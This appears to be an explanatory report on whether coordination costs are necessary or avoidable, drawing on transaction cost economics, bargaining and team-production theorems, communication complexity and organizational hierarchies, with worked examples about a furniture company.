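Most of these studies assume that a company that owns its supplier does so to get the supplier's products. *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014), by Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson, tested this with shipment records from American plants whose owner also had plants further along the production chain, as when a furniture company owns a sawmill. About half of these upstream plants reported no shipments to their owner's downstream plants.

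They suggested that companies own such plants in order to share intangible things, such as management skills and knowledge of customers. In support, they found that plants became more like the rest of the company after it bought them. This explanation is compatible with transaction cost economics, since know-how is hard to sell, and Monteverde and Teece had made know-how central to their own argument. But it differs from the explanation about brackets and dies, in which the company merges with its supplier to secure a physical part.

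Common ownership still affects where plants send the goods they ship. In *How Wide Is the Firm Border?* (2019), the same three economists and Mary Jialin Li estimated how much more a plant ships to a place where its owner has another plant that can use its products. One additional plant there increased shipments as much as cutting the distance by 40 percent. The estimate doesn't show how much of this effect comes from avoiding hold-up and how much from knowing what the other plant needs.

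### How much of the economy is transacting?

All of these tests compare one arrangement with another. In *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy* (1986), Wallis and North tried to add up transaction costs across the whole economy. They counted the wages of people who handle transactions inside firms and the whole output of industries such as banking, insurance and trade, whose main business is arranging exchanges. Their private-sector figure for 1970 is close to the 40 percent mentioned earlier. With government services included, the transaction sector grew from about a quarter of national output in 1870 to more than half in 1970.

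These figures measure total spending on transactions, which depends on how many transactions people make as well as the cost of each, so a rise doesn't show that transacting became more expensive. If the cost of a deal falls from $10 to $5 and people make 400 deals instead of 100, spending doubles from $1,000 to $2,000. Wallis and North thought that falling costs per exchange had helped the transaction sector grow by making more specialization worthwhile. For example, when a family buys clothes in a shop instead of sewing them at home, it helps pay a sales clerk's wages, which count as part of the sector.

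The total also leaves out costs that nobody is paid for, such as the hours customers spend comparing prices, and the value of deals that never happened because they were too expensive to arrange. It cannot show how much of the spending was wasted, because it counts a supervisor's wages the same way whether the supervisor prevents an expensive mistake or sits through pointless meetings.

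## How can a necessary coordination cost be told from an avoidable one?

Judging whether a coordination cost was wasted requires knowing what else people could have done. A necessary cost is one that every feasible arrangement would incur to reach the same result, under stated assumptions about information, interests and technology. An avoidable cost is one that a feasible change of arrangement or technology would remove at a net gain. Whether a cost counts as necessary or avoidable therefore depends on which conditions the analyst holds fixed.

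Suppose the furniture company has grown, and ten of its people meet for an hour every Monday to report on their work. Each person's time costs $60 an hour, so the meeting costs $600 a week, or $10 a minute. The office manager times it for a few weeks and finds that a typical hour looks like this.

| Part of the meeting | Minutes | Weekly cost | Change that would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out progress reports | 25 | $250 | Software |
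| Asking the boss for permission | 10 | $100 | Management |
| Arguing over who gets the next machine | 10 | $100 | Ownership |
| Discovering that two plans clash | 15 | $150 | None of these |

With better software, people could post their progress and read other people's reports when they needed them. They would still have to ask for permission, but by message. Most of these requests are for small purchases, so the boss could let each department spend up to $1,000 without asking. The argument over the machine is an influence cost, and selling the table department would end it, although the company might then spend the time negotiating with the new owner.

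The staff would still need the last 15 minutes of the meeting after all three changes. One Monday, the programmer mentions that the web shop will start selling benches in flat packs, and the warehouse manager says that the cartons won't fit the racks. Neither knew beforehand that the other needed to hear this. Replacing the staff with people who cared only about the company's profit would end the argument over the machine, but it wouldn't tell them one another's plans. They would still need this part of the meeting unless they already knew everything their colleagues knew.

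The result has to stay the same too. If the company cancels the meeting and finds out about the cartons when the first lorry arrives, it has saved $600 by accepting a worse result.

### Comparing one real arrangement with another

Any real meeting looks wasteful compared with a perfect one. In *Information and Efficiency*, Demsetz (1969) called this kind of comparison the nirvana approach, because it presents the choice as one "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". He wanted economists to compare real arrangements with one another. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was criticizing Kenneth Arrow. The criticism was a little harsh, since Arrow had himself asked which transaction costs people could avoid by changing their institutions.

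The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes Demsetz on three fallacies to which the nirvana approach is prone. A manager who wants to replace the Monday meeting with written reports could commit all three. He would commit the fallacy that the grass is always greener if he assumed that reports must be better because the meeting is bad. He would commit the fallacy of the free lunch if he forgot that reports take time to write, and the fallacy that people could be different if he expected everyone to report their own mistakes promptly.

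Williamson doubted that the ideal of zero transaction costs had a clear meaning. When Hodgson and Gindis (2007), in *An Interview with Oliver Williamson*, asked him about comparing ways of organizing, he wondered what the ideal would involve, perhaps unlimited rationality or free measurement. Comparing two real arrangements for the same transaction avoids this question, because one only needs to know which is cheaper.

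Williamson turned this advice into a rule, the remediableness criterion. In a 2012 survey with Steven Tadelis, he presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible one and implement it with an expected net gain. An alternative without transaction costs doesn't count as feasible, in government or in business. Tadelis and Williamson complain that policy analysts used to compare markets that had such costs with regulation that supposedly had none.

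The requirement to put the alternative in place matters just as much. Suppose posting and reading written reports would take each of the ten people 12 minutes a week, at a total weekly cost of $120. The reports would replace $250 worth of meeting time, saving the company $130 a week. But choosing the software, training everyone and moving the old records would cost $3,900, which would take 30 weeks to recover. If the team will work together for another 50 weeks, the change brings a net gain of $2,600, and reading reports aloud is an avoidable cost. If the company will break up the team after 20 weeks, the change would lose $1,300, so by Williamson's criterion the company should carry on as before. A new company with no records to move might still be right to start with written reports.

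In the 20-week case, the cost of reading reports aloud is neither necessary nor avoidable. Another feasible arrangement would eliminate it, but switching would cost more than it saved. Old organizations probably have many costs of this kind.

### Is everything that exists efficient?

The criterion comes close to Dahlman's uncomfortable conclusion that everything that exists is optimal, because an existing arrangement meets it if nobody has yet thought of a better one.

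Worker-managed firms are a good test case because they are rare. In *The labor-managed firm, Oliver Williamson, and me*, Dow (2022) recalls that Williamson believed they were rare because they were inefficient, while Dow thought market failures might be to blame. For example, workers may be unable to borrow enough to buy a firm they would run well. Rarity alone is consistent with both explanations. Williamson challenged Dow to identify policies that would improve matters, and Dow takes up that challenge in the article. This is how the criterion is supposed to work, but it puts the whole burden of proof on whoever wants a change.

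Williamson's defence was partly that competition removes bad arrangements. He wrote in 2005 that inefficiency "invites its own demise", because the parties can share the gain from switching to something better. But he didn't think this happened at once. He told Hodgson and Gindis that bureaucratic costs build up inside firms, and that managers may go on as usual until new leadership or competition forces a change. He also thought that Detroit's car makers had brought too much work inside the firm, and that Japanese competition had helped to correct the mistake. His presumption is therefore most convincing where rivals would punish an error, and less convincing for small wastes, such as 25 minutes lost on a Monday, which rarely bankrupt a company.

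Political obstacles are harder to deal with. The economist George Stigler concluded that American subsidies to sugar farmers were not inefficient. Consumers would be better off without them, but the farmers had a powerful lobby, and nobody could abolish the subsidies without spending resources to overcome it. By this reasoning, any privilege is efficient if the lobby defending it is strong enough.

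Williamson agreed that reformers should plan for politics. He wrote that the designers of California's electricity market left political and regulatory behaviour out of their plans and later blamed it for the results, though much of that behaviour was foreseeable. But he and Tadelis also let critics rebut the presumption of efficiency by showing that the obstacles to a better arrangement are "unfair".

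That exception is reasonable, but it means that the costs alone no longer settle whether a cost is avoidable. Suppose the head of the table department keeps the Monday meeting going by threatening to resign. Two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the threat is fair. It seems clearer to list such a cost separately, as one that persists because somebody has the power to protect it. Otherwise, readers could mistake the effect of that power for a difficulty of coordination.

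### Essential and accidental difficulty in software

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks drew a similar distinction between the essential and accidental difficulties of building software. The essential difficulties lie in working out what a program must do and how its parts fit together, while the accidental ones come from the way people produce software at a given time, for instance with slow machines or awkward programming languages.

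Brooks used the distinction to set a limit on what better tools could achieve. If accidental difficulties take up half of the 300 hours spent on a web shop, removing them all still leaves 150 hours of work. Removing them would give a tenfold improvement only if they took up at least 270 hours. Similarly, software that ends the reading of progress reports can't shorten the Monday meeting below 35 minutes.

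Brooks's distinction also depends on what is treated as fixed. He counted some difficulties as essential because a program has to conform to the institutions around it, however arbitrary they are. If an old quarrel between departments has left a company with eleven delivery rates, the programmer has to program all eleven, but a manager could abolish ten. Brooks also thought essential work could be done more cheaply. He recommended buying ready-made software where possible, which spreads its design cost over many customers.

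The parallel is weakest for incentive costs. A programmer working alone would still face Brooks's essential difficulties, but haggling over a price or lobbying for a machine requires at least two people with different interests.

### Could AI absorb coordination altogether?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Structural Dissolution*, argue that economists since Coase have asked only whether firms or markets coordinate more cheaply, and have taken for granted that there must always be separate parties to coordinate. They call this the coordination permanence assumption and think AI makes it obsolete.

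In Li and Zhao's account, people coordinate through language, through what they see, and through habit and observed behaviour. An AI system learns from records of all three, then takes over the coordination, for example by checking quality with cameras and computing how to share out resources that people used to negotiate over. Using the system produces more data, which improves it. Li and Zhao call this process Interface Internalization. Firms would still exist as legal entities with buildings and staff, but their economic role would be to supply data.

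Li and Zhao give the example of an imaginary ski region where a public authority records lessons, athletes' movements and snow conditions, and trains a model that resorts, instructors and equipment makers use. An instructor licenses decades of teaching material to the authority and earns a royalty whenever a learner anywhere in the world uses it. Li and Zhao offer no data on how the scheme would perform.

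Some of the savings are easy to believe. A resort would no longer need to ring round for a free instructor. At the furniture company, a system with access to everyone's plans might detect, before anybody meets, that the flat packs won't fit the racks. Better software, management and ownership had not removed the need for a meeting to find that problem, so Li and Zhao's argument has some force. The computing would still be a coordination cost, but perhaps a small one.

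However, the system can use only what somebody has recorded or told it. Suppose two resorts want the region's only spare snow machine on the same night. It is worth $9,000 to one and $6,000 to the other, and only the owners know these figures. If the machine is free and goes to whoever reports the higher value, both owners have a reason to exaggerate. The system could discourage this by charging the winner, but then it would be running an auction, which is a kind of market. It could also estimate the values from past bookings. That would leave less room for exaggeration, but owners who knew about it might change how they book.

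Conflicts of interest would also reappear in everyone's dealings with the authority. Li and Zhao accept that somebody would have to decide how to pay people for their data, set prices for using the model, and settle conflicts between regional and national authorities. They warn that without explicit rules for sharing revenue, the authority would keep all the value of the data. Setting and enforcing those rules would involve the bargaining and policing costs on Dahlman's list.

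The scheme could even create a new hold-up problem. Li and Zhao argue that no competitor could reproduce the model's accumulated training. An instructor who had already handed over thirty years of material would then have no comparable buyer if the authority halved the royalty. A contract could fix the royalty, but it would have to cover later versions of the model, as well as material that the authority had mixed with other people's. If the model learned from 200 instructors, no one could tell from its revenue how much each had contributed. Alchian and Demsetz describe the same problem among workers who load cargo together.

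Li and Zhao favour a public authority partly because they think it can credibly promise to be neutral. But people could doubt that promise for the same reason they could doubt head office's promise to leave the bracket workshop alone. Coordination between separate parties would disappear only if the system had everybody's knowledge and everybody accepted the same aims. Otherwise, AI could still make coordination far cheaper, but people would still negotiate over what the system should record and whose interests it should serve.

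### Three questions to ask about a cost

A cost comes from the task itself if one person who had all the relevant information and did the whole job alone would still bear it. For example, someone has to work out the order in which to build forty benches, however many people or firms are involved. A better method may reduce the cost of planning, but reorganizing the company won't remove the need to plan.

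One test is whether the cost follows from the parties' differing information and interests, so that it would appear in every arrangement that left their knowledge and aims unchanged. The programmer and the warehouse manager have to find out about the cartons whether they work for the same firm or different ones. If everyone shared one bank account, only the costs that come from differing information would remain.

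A coordination cost may be avoidable if it results from the arrangement chosen and another arrangement would eliminate it. The next step is to describe that alternative and work out whether the saving would exceed the cost of switching.

A single cost may be partly necessary and partly avoidable, so anyone who calls a cost necessary should say how much of it is. The conversation about the cartons takes two people 15 minutes, which costs $30. The company pays $150 because eight others sit through it, since nobody knows beforehand who will need to hear what. If software could reliably bring the right two people together, the company could avoid up to $120, less the cost of the software.

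One working arrangement without the cost is enough to show that the cost is avoidable. Showing that a cost is necessary is much harder, because the argument has to cover every possible arrangement, including those nobody has thought of. A mathematical proof can do this for some well-defined problems, but trying a dozen kinds of meeting can't, since a kind nobody tried might avoid the cost.

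## Which coordination costs has theory proved unavoidable?

Economists have proved that a few coordination costs are necessary. The proofs concern bargaining with private information, teams that share their output, communication, and the time it takes to combine information. Each result depends on assumptions, and the cost may disappear if one of them fails. Economists have also tried to prove that contracts must be incomplete, with less success.

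### Bargaining with private information

Suppose the furniture company wants to buy a used sander from a workshop. The sander is worth somewhere between nothing and $1,000 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only its own valuation. Talking, writing a contract and enforcing it all cost nothing. The company should get the sander whenever the sander is worth more to the company than to the workshop.

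Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure for such a sale. Each side writes down a price without seeing the other's, and if the company's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Both sides have a reason to bluff. In an equilibrium they found, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the workshop asks for two-thirds of its value plus $250, and the company offers two-thirds of its value plus $83. If the sander is worth $400 to the workshop and $600 to the company, the workshop asks for $517 and the company offers $483. They don't trade, although a sale would have gained them $200 in total.

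Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure that one buyer and one seller trade an indivisible object in exactly those cases where the buyer values it more. The proof assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, that neither side's value gives any clue to the other's, and that the two ranges of possible values are continuous and overlap. It also assumes that each side may refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and that nobody else contributes money.

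The proof covers every possible procedure by using the revelation principle. A mediator could privately ask each side for its true value and then bargain for both exactly as they would have done themselves. Neither side could gain by lying to the mediator, because if it could, it would already have bargained differently on its own. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both sides report honestly, so Myerson and Satterthwaite had to examine only those equivalents.

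However, getting honest reports requires a subsidy. If the company's price depended on its own report, the company would report too low a value. The mediator can remove this incentive by charging the company whatever the sander is worth to the workshop and paying the workshop whatever it is worth to the company. But if the sander is worth $400 to the workshop and $600 to the company, the company pays $400 and the workshop receives $600, so someone else must provide the other $200. The average shortfall is $167, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

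Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the company values the sander at least $250 more than the workshop does. Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure achieves this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gain would be 1/6 if every worthwhile trade took place, but the best possible procedure produces only 9/64. For the sander, the gain falls from $167 to $141, a loss of about 16 percent. The two sides miss 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

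The theorem therefore refutes the claim that free bargaining is always efficient, unless private information counts as a transaction cost. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, counts it as one and calls it fundamental. Under that definition the Coase theorem still holds, but it means little more than that people reach efficient agreements when nothing prevents them.

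The loss can disappear if the ranges don't overlap. If everyone knows that the sander is worth at most $400 to the workshop and at least $600 to the company, they can trade at $500. It can also disappear if only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, and at a fixed price of 2 they trade exactly when the buyer values it more. Correlation between the two values can help as well. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites work by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showing that the distribution of information matters. With many buyers and sellers, competition leaves less room for bluffing, so the loss becomes small.

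Another remedy is for both sides to commit themselves before they learn their values. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already found a scheme for efficient trade without a subsidy, but some participants expect to lose by it. If the sander's buyer and seller share the burden equally, a company with no use for the sander loses $83 on average, as does a workshop that values it at the full $1,000. Either would refuse to take part if it already knew its value. Before learning their values, however, each side expects to gain $83, so both would sign. This is a reason for long-term contracts, and perhaps for firms, since a department head can't easily withdraw from each internal trade that looks unfavourable. But department heads can still resign, so a firm only weakens the requirement that participation be voluntary.

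A profit-seeking broker does not solve this problem. If the company and the workshop can trade only through a broker, the broker profits most by allowing a sale only when their values differ by at least $500, which loses half of the possible gain.

### Sharing what a team produces

Two carpenters own a workshop together and split its earnings equally. Each hour that either of them works adds $60 to the total. The first hour of the day costs a carpenter the equivalent of $5 in effort, the second $15, and each later hour $10 more than the one before. Their joint gain, after subtracting effort, is highest if each works six hours, because the sixth costs $55 and the seventh would cost $65. But a carpenter receives only $30 of the $60 from an extra hour, so each stops after three. Their joint gain is then $270 a day instead of $360.

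A different way of dividing the earnings won't help. If one carpenter skips the sixth hour, the total falls from $720 to $660. To deter this, the workshop has to cut that carpenter's pay by at least $55. If nobody can tell who skipped the hour, it has to cut both carpenters' pay by at least $55 each, a total of at least $110, but it has only $60 less to share out.

Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed this problem for teams in general, and Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) gives the full proof. Deterring everyone in a team of n people from slacking even slightly would require cutting total pay by at least about n times the resulting fall in output. The proof assumes that people care only about their pay and their own effort, that they can vary their effort by small amounts, that nobody can observe anything except the team's total output, and that the members always share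 exactly what they produce.

The cost disappears if the team can give up some of its output. Suppose an outsider agrees to pay each carpenter $200 on days when the total reaches $720 and nothing on other days, and keeps the rest. Six hours of work cost a carpenter $180 in effort, so each is $20 better off doing the work, provided the other does too. The outsider keeps $320, and the carpenters could charge the outsider in advance for this right. Holmstrom concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships. Alchian and Demsetz had the owner watch the workers, but Holmstrom's owner only has to collect the money when the team misses its target.

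This remedy lets the outsider profit when the carpenters fall short. On a day when the total is $660, the outsider keeps all of it, which is $340 more than on a good day. The outsider could pay one carpenter $250 to skip an hour, and both would come out ahead at the other carpenter's expense. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) uses the outsider's temptation to cheat to explain why such schemes are less common than supervision. The scheme could also fail because, if each carpenter expects the other to stay at home, neither has any reason to work.

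Rayo (2017), in *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams*, discusses repeated dealings as another simple remedy. A carpenter who slacks may later lose the other carpenter's cooperation. But both remedies are simple only when hidden effort is the only problem. In a cycling team, each rider also knows privately how fit they are that day, and the team needs this information to decide which rider to support.

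Risk aversion also changes the result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, finds that an outsider's scheme doesn't generally produce the ideal effort from risk-averse people. A team that shares all its output can sometimes achieve that effort with Rasmusen's "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low.

Better measurement may be a more practical solution. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a team can nearly always share all its output and still give everyone the right incentives if it can measure enough separate features of it. The number of features must be larger than the total number of ways in which members can vary their work, divided by one less than the number of members. Two carpenters who can vary only their hours would need to measure three features, such as the number of benches, their finish and the amount of wasted wood.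 Ten such carpenters would need to measure only two.

### How much people have to tell one another

The costs in the last two examples come from conflicting interests. But even people who always told the truth would need to communicate, and theorists have asked how much.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could never collect all the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it concerns "particular circumstances of time and place". Prices make it unnecessary to report most of this knowledge. In Hayek's example, the users of tin need to know only that it has become more expensive, not whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

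Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, recount how Leonid Hurwicz, and later Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, turned this idea into mathematics by counting the separate numbers a procedure needs to confirm that an allocation is efficient. An allocation is efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. They found that market prices need as few numbers as any other procedure, provided that goods are divisible and there are, roughly speaking, no economies of scale. The count excludes tricks that pack several numbers into one, such as combining 12 and 34 into 1324 by alternating their digits, because a small error in the combined number could cause a large error in the numbers recovered from it.

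A single machine, however, cannot be divided. Suppose the bench and table departments have to share out a saw, a drill and a press. A saw may be worth little without a press, so each department has to value all seven possible combinations of machines. There are eight ways to share them out. In a bad case, seven of these are worth $100,000 to the company and one is worth $105,000, because the table department has a special use for exactly the combination it would get that way. Nobody can be sure of finding the best division without learning what that combination is worth to the table department, and the values of the other combinations may not reveal it.

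With L items there are 2ᴸ − 1 combinations. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure that always finds the best division of the items between two people needs, in the worst case, at least as much communication as one of them listing a value for every combination. This holds even if both people are honest. The proof allows any values, as long as adding items never makes a combination worth less. Segal explains in a survey that one way to confirm that a division is best is to give people prices and ask whether they would choose anything else they could afford. Any procedure that finds the best division must reveal such prices, which may differ from person to person, and the price of a combination may not equal the sum of its items' prices.

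For 30 items, the list has 1,073,741,823 entries. Nisan and Segal called communicating that many numbers "beyond the capabilities of any human or machine". Computers can now do it in seconds, but each additional item doubles the list. For 60 items, sending the list at a billion numbers a second would take more than 36 years. Somebody would also have to work out the value of each combination.

Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily reduce the communication required. When there are two departments, one easy method is to give all the machines to the department that values the whole set more. This always achieves at least half of the best possible value. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any larger share still requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of machines.

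People can need far less communication when their needs are less complicated. If the machines are substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one never makes a department want fewer of the others, then one price per machine is enough, and a fairly short exchange can find those prices. If each extra machine is merely worth less than the one before, finding the exact best division can still take an exponential amount of communication. If all the machines are identical, an exact answer requires one number for each possible quantity, but a close approximation requires far less.

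Few real departments place a different, unpredictable value on each of a billion combinations. The head of the table department may be able to explain its needs in one sentence, such as "a saw is useless without a press." A company can also buy machines that work well on their own, much as it can choose a standard bracket to avoid hold-up. The theorem is therefore a warning about problems with many items whose values depend on one another irregularly, and it doesn't set a large minimum cost for every decision about sharing resources.

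### How long it takes to combine information

The furniture company, now much larger, has received 1,024 proposals for a new bench and wants to find the best one. One manager could compare them all, or several could divide the work and do it at the same time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors with limited capacity and asked how the number of managers affects the delay.

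Suppose a manager needs one step to read a proposal and compare it with the best one so far. Each of P managers takes an equal share of N proposals and picks the best of that share, which takes N/P steps. The managers then pair up, and one in each pair compares the other's choice with their own and keeps the better one. The managers who made these comparisons pair up again, and this repeats until one proposal is left. This method is the fastest in Radner's model. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) gives its total time as N/P + log₂P steps, where log₂P is the number of times P can be halved before reaching 1.

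| Managers | Steps to review own share | Steps to combine results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 512 | 1 | 513 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| 256 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The first extra manager saves 511 steps, but doubling the number of managers from 512 to 1,024 saves none. *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (Van Zandt, 1994) describes a model in which all the processors share one memory, so passing on a result takes no time. That reduces the delay in narrowing 1,024 proposals to one to ten steps, which is the minimum because each comparison eliminates one of two proposals, so each step can at best halve the number remaining. The work also requires at least 1,023 comparisons, however the company organizes it.

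A poor arrangement can take much longer than this minimum. If 32 managers each review 32 proposals and all report to the same boss, the boss must then go through 32 results, for a total of 64 steps. Radner's method needs only 37 with the same 32 reviewers and no separate boss, so at least 27 of the 64 steps are avoidable. In Radner's fastest hierarchy, managers have subordinates of different ranks and continue to review proposals themselves. Schulte and Grüner found that when managers sometimes make mistakes, this hierarchy also picks the best proposal more often than the two more regular hierarchies they compared it with.

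The minimum number of steps would be lower if someone could compare more than two proposals at once. Comparing 32 at a time would take two rounds. A faster worker needs the same number of steps but spends less time on each. At ten minutes a step, one person needs about 171 hours for the whole job and 512 people need 110 minutes. At a thousandth of a second a step, a single processor finishes in about a second, so the delay hardly matters.

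Delay is more harmful when conditions keep changing, because the company then acts on old information. In Van Zandt's model, a central office divides a resource among shops whose needs change from period to period. With 1,024 shops, the calculation takes 14 periods. If the company instead forms 32 divisions of 32 shops, each division can divide its share using information only nine periods old, but this requires 3,201 operations instead of 3,073, and the centre's decisions rely on information up to 18 periods old. If managers' time costs anything, there is a best size for the company, and it becomes smaller as conditions change faster. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) also identifies advantages of size, such as sharing information and spreading different risks.

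Another common measure of how coordination grows is the number of links between people. If all n people in an organization deal directly with one another, they need n(n − 1)/2 links. A hierarchy in which everyone except the head has one boss needs only n − 1. For 1,024 people, that is 523,776 links compared with 1,023. n − 1 is the minimum needed to connect everyone, because each link can join at most one more person or group to the rest. The larger number is necessary only if everyone must deal directly with everyone else, which few organizations require.

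But a hierarchy saves links by making messages take longer routes. In a company of 1,023 people where every manager has two subordinates, a message between two workers at the bottom may need 18 handoffs, up to the head and back down. If each handoff preserves 90 percent of the meaning, as in the earlier example of control loss, only about 15 percent arrives. If each manager had 32 subordinates, a company of about the same size would need at most four handoffs, and 66 percent would arrive. The number of links doesn't measure this distortion or the demands that 32 subordinates place on a manager's attention.

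### Must contracts have gaps?

Williamson explained incomplete contracts by bounded rationality, while Grossman and Hart assumed them without an explicit explanation. In Grossman and Hart's approach, ownership matters only because contracts have gaps. Peter Klein (2013) notes in *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* that critics such as Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole considered the missing explanation a major weakness.

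Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, showed that being unable to describe every future event in advance, the usual explanation for incomplete contracts, need not matter by itself. Suppose the company wants the workshop to make a part for next year's bench, but neither side can yet describe the part. They do know that the best design will either be worth $100,000 to the company and cost $40,000 to make, or be worth $80,000 and cost $60,000. They can write a contract that sets a price for each case without mentioning the part's shape or material, and fill in those details when they learn which part they need.

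Either side may lie about which case has occurred, so Maskin and Tirole have the contract set out a procedure that makes honesty the best choice. For example, the workshop might be able to challenge the company's claim, after which the company would face a choice that exposes a lie and leads to a fine. If the procedure works, the parties do as well as if they could have described every possible part from the start.

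This result requires both parties to foresee their possible gains and losses, and how likely each is, even if they can't foresee the events that will cause them. Both must also learn the facts afterwards. The best contract must treat any two situations with equivalent payoffs the same way, which it may not do if one situation suggests that somebody has been slacking. The parties must also be able to commit not to renegotiate. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) explicitly limits the claim to the problem of describing events. Contracts may still fall short for other reasons.

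The promise not to renegotiate is the hardest condition to accept. A contract can deter lying by threatening an outcome that would be bad for both sides, such as cancelling a profitable order. But if that happened, both would prefer to replace the contract and go ahead with the order. Someone who expects this has less reason to fear the threat. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already found that the parties' freedom to replace a contract severely limits what it can do.

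Maskin and Tirole replied that perfectly rational people should in principle find a way to commit themselves. They also showed that, in the usual kind of economic model, unforeseen events need not matter even if the parties can renegotiate, as long as they are at least slightly averse to risk. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous foundation. Maskin and Tirole list it among the special cases in which the best possible contract is no contract at all. Tirole (1999) saw a possible divide in the profession between economists content with simple models that captured something real and those worried about the foundations.

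Neither side proved that all contracts must be incomplete. Maskin and Tirole did show that the inability to foresee everything is not enough to explain incomplete contracts if people are otherwise perfectly rational. But the foresight they assume seems unrealistic, because a furniture company that has never thought of selling benches in flat packs is unlikely to know how probable that change is or how much it would be worth. Williamson's explanation therefore remains plausible for real people, although it rests on how people think and no theorem proves it. Better foresight would reduce this cost, but renegotiation would remain a problem for anyone who couldn't make a binding promise not to change the contract.

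Klein describes later work in which Oliver Hart and Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka argue that parties sometimes deliberately leave out of a contract events they could easily have described. A clause about one event can become a reference point in arguments about others. For example, if the company agrees to pay more when the price of steel rises, the workshop may feel entitled to the same treatment when wages rise. Leaving out the steel clause could then save the parties more in later quarrels than they lose by not having it.

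## What happened inside organizations when coordination became cheaper?

Coase could not say whether the telephone would make firms larger or smaller, because it made both buying and organizing cheaper. Half a century later, Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* that information technology would shift work from firms to markets. They published the full article in 1987.

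### Did computers favour markets?

Outside suppliers can often produce more cheaply, as Williamson accepted, but dealing with them usually costs more than giving an order inside the firm. Malone and colleagues reasoned that if computers make all coordination cheaper, the market's disadvantage in coordination shrinks while its advantage in production remains.

Suppose a drawer handle costs the furniture company $10 to make and $2 to coordinate. An outside supplier can make it for $8, but arranging the purchase adds $5. Making the handle costs $12 and buying it costs $13, so the company makes its own. If computers halve both coordination costs, making it costs $11 and buying it costs $10.50, so the company should buy. In the earlier table based on Coase's rule, an equal percentage fall would not have moved the boundary, because production costs were the same either way.

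Malone and colleagues expected two other changes to favor markets. Flexible machinery would make it cheaper to tailor a product to one buyer, and electronic links would make it cheaper to send suppliers a complicated product description. They thought hierarchies would survive where products were still tailored and hard to describe. They sometimes counted a company tied to a single outside supplier as a hierarchy, though it would count as a hybrid in this report. So their prediction covers both how many suppliers a company deals with and how much it makes itself.

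Their main example was air travel. Computerized reservation systems raised travel agents' share of bookings from 35 to 70 percent, at the expense of the airlines' own sales departments. But some of the cost of selling seats moved elsewhere. United's system initially let agents book only United's flights, and American's listed American's flights first. Other airlines and the regulator forced both to end the bias, but United and American kept charging the other airlines a significant fee for the service.

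In trucking, by contrast, computer monitoring increased vertical integration. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) cites research by George Baker and Thomas Hubbard on computers that monitor how carefully a trucker drives. A driver who owns the truck has a good reason to look after it, while an employee may not. Once companies could check on their employees' driving, they had less need to rely on independent owners.

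Cheaper coordination also led to closer ties between companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway* lists strategic alliances and just-in-time manufacturing alongside electronic markets. The 1987 prediction therefore seems too general. Technology favours markets when it helps buyers compare suppliers, but it favours firms when it helps managers monitor employees.

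### Knowing the answer or asking the boss

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model that explains why cheaper coordination can also have opposite effects inside a firm. In his model, a hierarchy exists so that people don't have to learn everything. Workers run into problems, and somebody has to solve each one before production can continue. A worker can either learn how to solve a kind of problem or ask a manager who already knows. The cheapest arrangement is for workers to learn how to solve the common problems and ask about the rare ones.

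Suppose a worker in the furniture factory runs into a jammed drill 40 times a week, warped timber 12 times, a missing part 4 times and a faulty drawing twice. Knowing how to deal with each problem costs $60 a week in training and higher pay. The worker can instead ask a manager, which takes ten minutes of the manager's time at $1 a minute. Asking about warped timber would cost $120 a week, so the worker should learn to deal with it. Asking about missing parts would cost $40, so the worker should ask.

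In the table, a messaging system cuts the time each question takes to four minutes, and a searchable manual cuts the cost of knowing each kind of problem to $30. The manager has 30 hours a week for questions.

| | Kinds of problem the worker solves | Questions per worker | Manager's minutes per worker | Workers per manager | Weekly cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 6 | 60 | 30 | $180 |
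| Messaging system | 1 | 18 | 72 | 25 | $132 |
| Searchable manual | 3 | 2 | 20 | 90 | $110 |
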